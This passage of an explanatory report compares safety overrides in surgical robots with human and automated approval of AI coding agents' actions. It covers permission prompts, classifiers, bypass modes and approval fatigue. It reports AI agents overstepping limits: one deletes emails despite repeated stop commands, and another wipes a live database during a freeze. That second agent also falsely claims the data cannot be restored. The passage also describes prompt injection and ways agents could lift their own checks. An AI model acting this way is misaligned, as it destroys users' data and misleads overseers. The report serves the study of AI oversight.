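These percentages are shares of reports, and nearly every report exists because something went wrong. US surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations in the same period. About one report in ten describes an interruption, but if the database contained every interruption, teams would have interrupted about one operation in 1,600.

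The true rate is probably higher, because many events go unreported. The 780 conversions come to about 0.04 percent of operations, while studies at individual hospitals found that device failures led to conversion in 0.9 percent of operations on average. Underreporting probably explains much of this gap, though some of it may reflect differences between those hospitals and the country as a whole.

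Reporting also changed over time. The database recorded about 550 events per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011, and about 1,000 per 100,000 in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the robots had attracted much more publicity. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007, so the rise in total events is only weak evidence that the robots had become more dangerous.

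From 2007 to 2013, the database recorded about 90 conversions per 100,000 operations in a group that mainly covered heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 29 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest the rate was higher in the first group because those operations are more complex and surgeons in these fields have less experience with robots.

Deciding when to convert can be hard. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed, causing a non-recoverable fault. The surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation ran very long, carbon dioxide escaped from the body cavity it was holding open, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to the faulty part, poor preparation for such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision.

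### Recalls and reports from 2025 and 2026

Some recently recalled robots could keep working when they should have stopped. In December 2025 Intuitive began correcting 47 da Vinci 5 consoles whose outdated software could turn off one of the surgeon's displays, removing depth perception, or both, leaving the surgeon unable to see. With both displays off, the instruments stayed active because the robot did not treat the loss as a fault.

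The surgeon could halt the instruments by lifting their head out of the viewer, and could press the emergency stop at any point. According to the FDA record, the bedside assistant should use a separate monitor to move the instruments into a safe space before restarting the robot.

A month earlier, Intuitive had told hospitals to stop using certain robots in a recall of 219 units. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) explains that the company had introduced a test for bent screws in the arms, which can eventually break. The test did not tell technicians whether an arm had passed or failed, so arms that failed remained in use. The unconnected monitor on Taiwan's Puyuma trains had the same weakness.

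The number of recalled units does not show how many failed during surgery or how many patients were harmed. A recall in March 2026 was more clearly linked to injuries. Intuitive withdrew a type of staple cartridge for its robots after reports of four serious injuries and one death, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The company was investigating incomplete staple lines. A defect like that can injure a patient even if the robot's arms and emergency stop work properly.

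The problems reported with other surgical robots depend on the work the robots do. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, found 265 events in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021. Misplaced screws accounted for 61.5 percent, mechanical failures for 8.7 percent and software failures for 6.8 percent. In another 21.9 percent, staff noticed before placing a screw that the robot was imprecise, so they could still stop without having to correct a misplaced one.

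*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found 140 reports about joint-replacement robots between July 2012 and December 2025. Of the five systems, ROSA accounted for 46 reports and MAKO for 45. These counts alone can't show which system is safer.

### How quickly teams can reach the patient

To take over by hand, a team has to undock the robot by disconnecting it from the patient and moving it out of the way. For *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) timed this at a German hospital. Six teams practised on a manikin in simulated cardiac arrest, three with a da Vinci Xi robot and three with Medtronic's Hugo.

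The teams ran the exercise twice on one day, with a debriefing and a new flowchart in between. They repeated it without warning three to five months later, with some different members. The average time before someone began chest compressions fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 47 in the second and 32 in the third.

Undocking the robot took about 30 seconds in the first round and 33 in the third. The teams saved time by starting to undock after 7 seconds instead of 19, and by beginning compressions sooner once the robot was out of the way. Only one in three teams turned on the operating room lights in the first round, but all of them did in the third. Rehearsal seems to have improved the teams' coordination more than their handling of the robot.

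The da Vinci took an average of 21 seconds to undock and the Hugo took 41, but chest compressions began at about the same time with both. In five of the nine Hugo exercises, someone started compressions after the instruments were out but before the team had finished undocking. Hübler and colleagues still prefer a rule that teams undock completely before starting compressions, because it is easier to see that the robot has gone than to check that no instrument remains inside the patient.

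These times are probably close to a best case. The same staff had previously needed 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci from real patients and 5.6 minutes for a Hugo, though without the pressure of an emergency. The exercise also did not cover severe bleeding or conversion to open surgery. Conversion would take longer because the surgeon still has to open the patient.

Zattoni and colleagues rehearsed open conversion in 20 simulations of robotic prostate surgery. According to the review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, practice cut the time to conversion by 55.2 percent. Slower conversions tended to have more errors. Most errors happened because tasks had no clear order, and many involved people getting in each other's way or contaminating sterile equipment.

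### Whether teams prepare for it

*Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) said that traditional robotic training typically did not teach operating room staff who should do what in an emergency. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people who work with surgical robots in ten countries. Twenty-eight worked in units with a formal emergency undocking protocol, 17 did not, and seven did not know.

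A team that has a protocol may not have practised it, and people who join an expert panel may work in better-prepared hospitals than average. Even so, 35 of the 52 had experienced at least one emergency undocking. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* reports that seven of 25 nursing staff in a Brazilian hospital had encountered one, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems. An emergency undocking is unlikely in any one operation, but many people who work with surgical robots for years will probably face one.

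All 40 members of Ryan and colleagues' panel who voted on the question agreed that a robotic arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way, either with a hand-held keyhole instrument or by opening the patient and reaching the vessel directly. The panel also agreed unanimously that manual release tools should be immediately accessible.

If the team cannot control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the panel wanted the instruments out immediately. A trained assistant may then open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed. But 98 percent agreed that the bedside team should not remove any instruments until the surgeon at the console explicitly tells them to. This reduces the risk that someone removes the arm holding a vessel shut, but it also means the team must wait for the surgeon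 to recognise the emergency.

The panel agreed least on the statement that the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to undock, even if the bleeding is not under control. It passed with 83 percent agreement, just above the required 80. A surgeon who continues might close the vessel within seconds, or might delay the team while the patient loses more blood.

The panel voted on individual steps but not on their order, which the researchers arranged afterwards. Twelve of the 37 agreed statements also depend on the robot's design. Hospitals therefore need to test the full sequence on their own equipment.

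### Keeping the skill to finish by hand

Intuitive Surgical's *Instruments and Accessories User Manual* (2023) tells surgical teams to have backup equipment available and be prepared to convert. The surgeon must also be able to finish the operation without the robot, but conversions are too rare to provide much practice. Ryan and colleagues put the reported conversion rate at about 1 percent. At that rate, a surgeon who performs 100 robotic operations a year would average about one conversion a year and have a 37 percent chance of going a given year without one.

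Some surgeons now seldom do keyhole hernia repairs without a robot. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* found that robots' share of these repairs in one US health system rose from 8.7 percent in 2017 to 66.0 percent by 2024. Sixty-two percent of the surgeons used only one of the two approaches, robotic or conventional. The researchers were concerned that fewer surgeons could do keyhole repairs without a robot, but they did not measure skill, and a surgeon who always uses the robot may still be able to operate well without it.

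*Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of gallbladder surgery, warns that trainees who spend time learning the robot may get less practice in conventional keyhole surgery. It recommends that they demonstrate competence in robotic, keyhole and open surgery.

The problem may be most serious in chest surgery, where an urgent conversion can require a difficult open operation. *Complex Thoracic Resections in the Minimally Invasive Era* concludes that many trainees now have fewer chances to learn open chest surgery, though the skill is not lost. The review found no proof that competence has declined irreversibly. Robots are only partly responsible for the reduced practice, because conventional keyhole surgery has also replaced many open operations.

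There is good evidence that surgeons get less practice at operating by hand, but much weaker evidence that this has harmed patients. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how surgeons with different amounts of open-surgery experience perform in emergency conversions to open surgery. Until then, hospitals have good reason to make sure someone with recent experience of open surgery is available whenever a robot is in use.

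## How people approve the actions of AI agents

An infusion pump's dose check and a train's automatic brake guard against a person's mistakes. With AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, a person guards against the system's mistakes. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or deleting a file, and a person approves or rejects it in a permission prompt. Approving a dangerous action is much like a nurse's mistake of overriding a correct dose warning, while rejecting a harmless action causes a needless delay.

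Most of the research is about coding agents, which write and run software. One of the most widely used is Claude Code, made by the US company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running commands or changing files.

### How a permission prompt differs from a warning

Alarm fatigue should be at least as much of a problem with permission prompts as with dose warnings. A pump warns only when a dose is outside a limit, but a permission prompt appears before every action of a certain kind. When dangerous commands are rare, nearly all the prompts are about harmless ones, and the user answers them all with the same key, as British train drivers do at caution signals.

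Like a stopped train, a paused agent is usually in a safe state, so an unnecessary approval prompt mostly wastes time. But prompts can come very often. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, agents took about nine actions for every message the user typed. Not all of these actions needed approval, but a developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

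Other findings may not apply to agents. A nurse knows what dose she meant to program, so a warning can reveal a slip at once. A developer is more like a signaller who has only the driver's description, because the developer did not choose the agent's command and may not understand it. However, the developer does know what the agent was supposed to do, which the agent may have misunderstood.

Agents also face deliberate attacks, which can be designed to look routine in a way that a mistyped dose is not. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear approvers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

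### Anthropic's automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to allow something dangerous.

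The classifier's first stage is quick and tends to block, and its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and adding the second cut this to 0.4 percent. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 percent on a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

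In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, but did not say how careful human review usually is.

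### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how people approve an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

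The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

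| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### What a person adds to the classifier

Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command before it ran would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 percent), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

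If the two checks had failed independently, the combined rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 0.905

or 90.5 percent. The actual figure is lower because testers did worst on the commands where the classifier needed help. They caught 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only six of the 116 that it missed, about 5 percent. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

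The 5 percent figure is uncertain because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 116 misses could all come from one or two commands shown to many testers, and another set of commands might give a very different result.

Having a person work alongside the classifier adds little for the effort involved. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to answer (both figures are invented). A person working alone, who caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, would catch about one for every ten hours spent answering prompts. A person working alongside the classifier would need about 244 hours to catch one that it had missed. That might be worthwhile if the command could destroy a company's main database, but hardly if it could only delete a folder that the user can restore from a backup.

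The result would be much worse if people could overrule the classifier's blocks. If they answered as the testers did, they would release 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and only 137, or 13 percent of all the dangerous commands, would remain blocked. In practice, people would probably look harder at a rare prompt with a warning than at a routine request.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results in the article announcing that the classifier would become the default for many customers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt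 injection.

The testers also risked little, because the code and computer systems were not theirs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of 107 practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, also found that how closely people checked an AI depended on the stakes and the time available. The rate among developers working on their own projects is therefore probably higher than 13.6 percent.

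Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and low stakes do not so easily explain this because the stakes were the same throughout. Habit or tiredness is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that testers who approve everything quickly reach 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Placing the dangerous command at random would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

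The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. A tester could have caught every dangerous command by rejecting every prompt, but would have finished no work. The earlier figure of 0.4 percent suggests that the classifier did not reach 89 percent by blocking nearly everything, but that figure comes from an older version of the classifier and from Anthropic's own staff.

Even so, developers with a real stake would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The classifier quite likely beats typical users at spotting obvious dangers. The experiment provides much less evidence about how well a careful engineer would review a few important changes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on.

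### Approval rates in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the August article. The March article put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve actions carelessly, just as a high override rate doesn't by itself show that nurses ignore dose warnings. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who checked every command and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. The 3 percent of prompts that users reject probably include many harmless actions that they didn't want.

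Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts, so people do not approve everything an agent puts in front of them. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the whole approach and comes when the user is still thinking about the task. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another design or wanting to add a step, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much less carefully they read individual prompts.

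### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

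Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real projects and real consequences, but users chose their own mode. People doing risky work on production systems may have kept manual approval because they wanted more control, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Sessions with the classifier may also run longer without interruption, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against the classifier.

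The gap could also have come from how sessions were flagged. Suppose three in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag all three. If they flag 48 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 125 of every 10,000 sessions with the classifier, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent with the classifier, even though the modes are equally safe. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Harm per 1,000 sessions in each mode, or per 1,000 similar tasks, would be much more informative.

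### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Developers also check an agent's work after it has finished. On GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, which a person reviews before it is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

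Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Overall, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

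The researchers think the most likely explanation is that reviewers came to approve by habit, but the agents may also have written better code. All the main agents received updates that year, and reviewers would approve better code more often and comment on it less.

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have grown careless only about agents, or only the agents may have improved. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the later ones were easier, though size is a poor guide to quality.

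Yu and colleagues also tested whether approval rose with a reviewer's experience or with the calendar date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which is evidence against the explanation that approval rose because all agents' code steadily improved. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate for someone with only 10 or 20 reviews. Developers may also have learned with experience to give agents better instructions, which would improve the code in their own projects.

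The median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers suggest that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change, but this is a guess because GitHub records when a review arrives, not how long the person spent reading.

The study did not directly measure code quality. Counting how often approved changes later caused faults or had to be undone would help distinguish habit from justified trust. The Claude Code team uses this kind of measure to find the least human review time that does not increase incidents or reversed changes, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026).

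### Checking the code but not the actions

Careful code review may not make up for careless approval of actions, because a command can delete data or send a password elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

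Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because those who know more about the risks may just be more honest about their habits. But the survey gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents would be enough to make them review actions closely.

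In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Records of real sessions show that users are active but mostly react to results. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns (one user message and the agent's response). They pushed back after about 46 percent of their messages, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. Baumann and colleagues do not report approval rates for permission prompts, so their data can't confirm Anthropic's figures. The developers volunteered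 to publish their sessions, so they may be unusually engaged.

Correcting an agent afterwards works well for a bug, which the user can find and fix, but is too late for a deleted database. Users may also miss faults that don't stop the program from working. In SWE-chat, users pushed back just as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code, but that code introduced about four times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves.

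### When people catch more

Human approval worked much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the person had asked for.

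One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the seven excessive actions and still allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and several differences could explain it. Excessive actions made up 39 percent of all actions, so people soon had reason to be suspicious. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a shell command can be hard to read. 18 prompts are also too few for much fatigue to develop.

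Whether an action was excessive was also partly a matter of taste. In the same group, 88 percent approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. People approved 40 percent of the excessive actions, but someone who approved the call may have read the prompt and liked the idea, so these approvals may not all have been oversights.

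Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to decide. They blocked 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than in the group that answered all 18 prompts. A short session is a poor test of fatigue, but the result suggests that people may also need a better explanation of why a prompt deserves attention.

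Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. This has some support from the developers who said they look harder at deletions and extra privileges. But the approach depends on whether software can identify the important actions and whether prompts show what would change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. This may be because careful people do both, but the comparison also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

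### Limits that the user never stated

The classifier's 89 percent came from clearly dangerous commands, but an agent can also do harm with an ordinary command aimed at the wrong thing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checkers of three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

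Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, or 54 percent, and blocked 19 of the 52 that were within it. In repeat tests of the same 24 actions, it approved 10 in one and 16 in another, so the exact rate is unreliable. The checkers of the other two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, approved 93 and 80 percent of those agents' out-of-scope actions, respectively.

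Stronger models did not solve the problem, because the checkers mostly lacked information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. The checkers were like an infusion pump that has a dose range for the drug but no record of what the doctor ordered for the patient.

A person could add much more here than Anthropic's experiment suggests. The user who asked for the cleanup probably knows whose files should be deleted, while Anthropic's testers did not know the systems they were working on that well. But Yang and colleagues did not test people, and a user who approves by reflex would not apply that knowledge. Even an attentive user might not be able to tell whose files they are if the command lists them by number.

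The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named user. With these limits, Claude Code's checker missed 8 percent of the same out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked 2 percent of the permitted ones. The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

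## Who may lift an AI agent's limits, and who can stop it

A limit that a user writes into a request affects what the agent tries to do, but it cannot block an action. The program that runs the agent blocks actions according to its permission settings. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that instructions in a prompt don't change what the program allows. Override authority over a coding agent therefore lies in the permission settings.

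### From one approval to no checks

The narrowest override in Claude Code is to approve one action in a permission prompt. The next action of that kind brings another prompt.

A user can also create a standing rule that allows a class of actions. Such a rule can be as narrow as a single test command, but one that allows every command starting with "python" is extremely broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs.

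Changing the agent's permission mode is the widest override. In "accept edits" mode, the agent can edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. In bypass mode, nearly every action runs immediately. Anthropic's guide to these settings, *Permission modes*, says to use bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the user's computer.

Many users had chosen the wider overrides by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among active users of the command-line version, 5 percent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for Python or similar tools that allowed almost anything in practice. These users made up nearly all of the 49.5 percent who had created any rule for shell commands.

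These figures describe settings and don't measure harm. Some of the bypass sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic advises, but the company doesn't say how many. The figures also predate August, when Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default for many customers.

OpenAI found the same habit among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command starting with "python". One user had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off. The researchers blame frustration with constant prompts. Strict limits and slow menus similarly lead nurses to run infusion pumps outside the drug library.

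### Who can lift which limit

Some limits remain even in bypass mode. Deny rules, which forbid an action, apply in every mode. Claude Code also asks before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command, so a tired user can't approve it hours later. Users can turn off this prompt too, with a setting whose name includes the words "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

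A company's administrators can forbid bypass mode and set deny rules that developers cannot override. They can also give auto mode's classifier a list of things to block, but Anthropic's *Auto mode config* warns that a developer's exception can override an entry on that list. A company that wants a limit that developers cannot override has to use a deny rule.

Unlike an infusion pump, an AI agent might also lift its own limits, for example by editing its settings file. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's settings file if that file would turn on bypass mode. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules also block the agent from typing commands into its own interface or starting another agent without checks.

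### Blocks that the user can lift

Most of the classifier's blocks are soft limits, which the user can lift by approving the blocked action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. The approval must be specific. For example, to let the agent force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, the user must name the branch as well as the action. Unless the user says otherwise, the approval covers one action.

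Other blocks are hard limits within auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode, which takes one keyboard shortcut.

Leaving auto mode can remove more protection than the user expects. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends broad standing rules that allow commands, because commands that matched them would skip the classifier. It restores those rules when the user leaves auto mode. If a user once made a rule allowing Python, switching to manual mode to get one action past the classifier may therefore also let every Python program run without a check. The crew of the locomotive Tangmere made a similar mistake when they opened a valve to cancel one brake application and also disabled TPWS.

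### Back to manual approval

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

Isolated classifier mistakes would rarely trigger this. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At that rate, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions, and if mistakes were independent, the chance that any given three actions were all wrongly blocked would be about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore usually have a common cause. The agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't, or the classifier may lack the information that a particular server belongs to the company. Anthropic says missing information of this kind is the usual reason.

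A person can often supply that information, so there is good reason to ask one. But if the agent is doing something dangerous, asking passes the decision to a person, who is the weaker check. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The experiment did not test prompts that follow several blocks, and people may well read those more carefully. Listing the earlier blocks and the reason for each would give them more reason to do so. Auto mode could also stay off until the user turned it back on, so that approving one action would not restart it.

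Nobody is available to answer a prompt in an unattended run. In March 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run if the agent's actions were repeatedly blocked. According to the current guide, it now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. That avoids losing a night's work to a false alarm but gives a misguided agent more attempts.

### How OpenAI's Codex differs

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. By default, the sandbox limits the agent to the project's files and turns off network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands that stay inside the sandbox need no approval. To go outside it, the agent requests approval from the user or, in a mode called Auto-review, from a second AI agent.

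Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrow override for these denials. The user picks one denied action from a list and approves it for one retry. Codex records the approval, and the reviewer checks the action again. The reviewer can still refuse it if company policy doesn't let users lift that kind of denial. The European Train Control System similarly limits its override by speed, time and distance.

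By default, Codex stops working on a request after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code instead shows a prompt that one keypress can clear. Stopping is usually safer, but a user can still type "continue" without finding out what went wrong.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including the results of the agent's earlier commands. Those results could help it identify whose files a command would delete, but they also expose it to any hostile text they contain. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer missed the largest share of out-of-scope actions, so the extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions.

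Auto-review never checks an action that stays inside the sandbox, such as deleting unsaved work in the project folder. In OpenAI's own tests with artificial cases, it also missed about 10 percent of the actions in which an agent went too far.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Permission settings control what an agent may start, but stopping one that is already doing harm is a separate problem. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, found this in February 2026 after connecting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

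The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox it began deleting messages without approval. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and "killed all the processes on the host", as she put it in a screenshot quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

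TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider report, says only that it tried to delete them. All these accounts depend on Yue's own posts, though her screenshots support her description.

Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction to wait. An AI model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the program replaces older messages with a summary. The large inbox apparently triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive.

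The same thing can happen in Claude Code. Its classifier blocks actions that conflict with a limit the user stated in conversation, but compaction can remove that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit the user needs guaranteed.

The reports don't establish why the stop commands failed, and compaction doesn't explain it. The agent may not have read new messages until it had finished a batch of deletions. In any case, a stop command sent as a chat message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, and a malfunctioning agent may not. Ending the processes worked because it didn't require the agent's cooperation.

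### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software-tools company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands, so in practice it was only an instruction.

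The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation listed database changes as part of a rollback.

The agent's false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had given up or overwritten the recoverable data. Therac-25 operators had a similar problem when the machine's screen showed little or no dose after an overdose. After an emergency stop, people need evidence of what happened from a source other than the machine they just stopped.

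Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separation protects better against this kind of accident because it still works when the user chooses the wrong mode.

### What a stop has to reach

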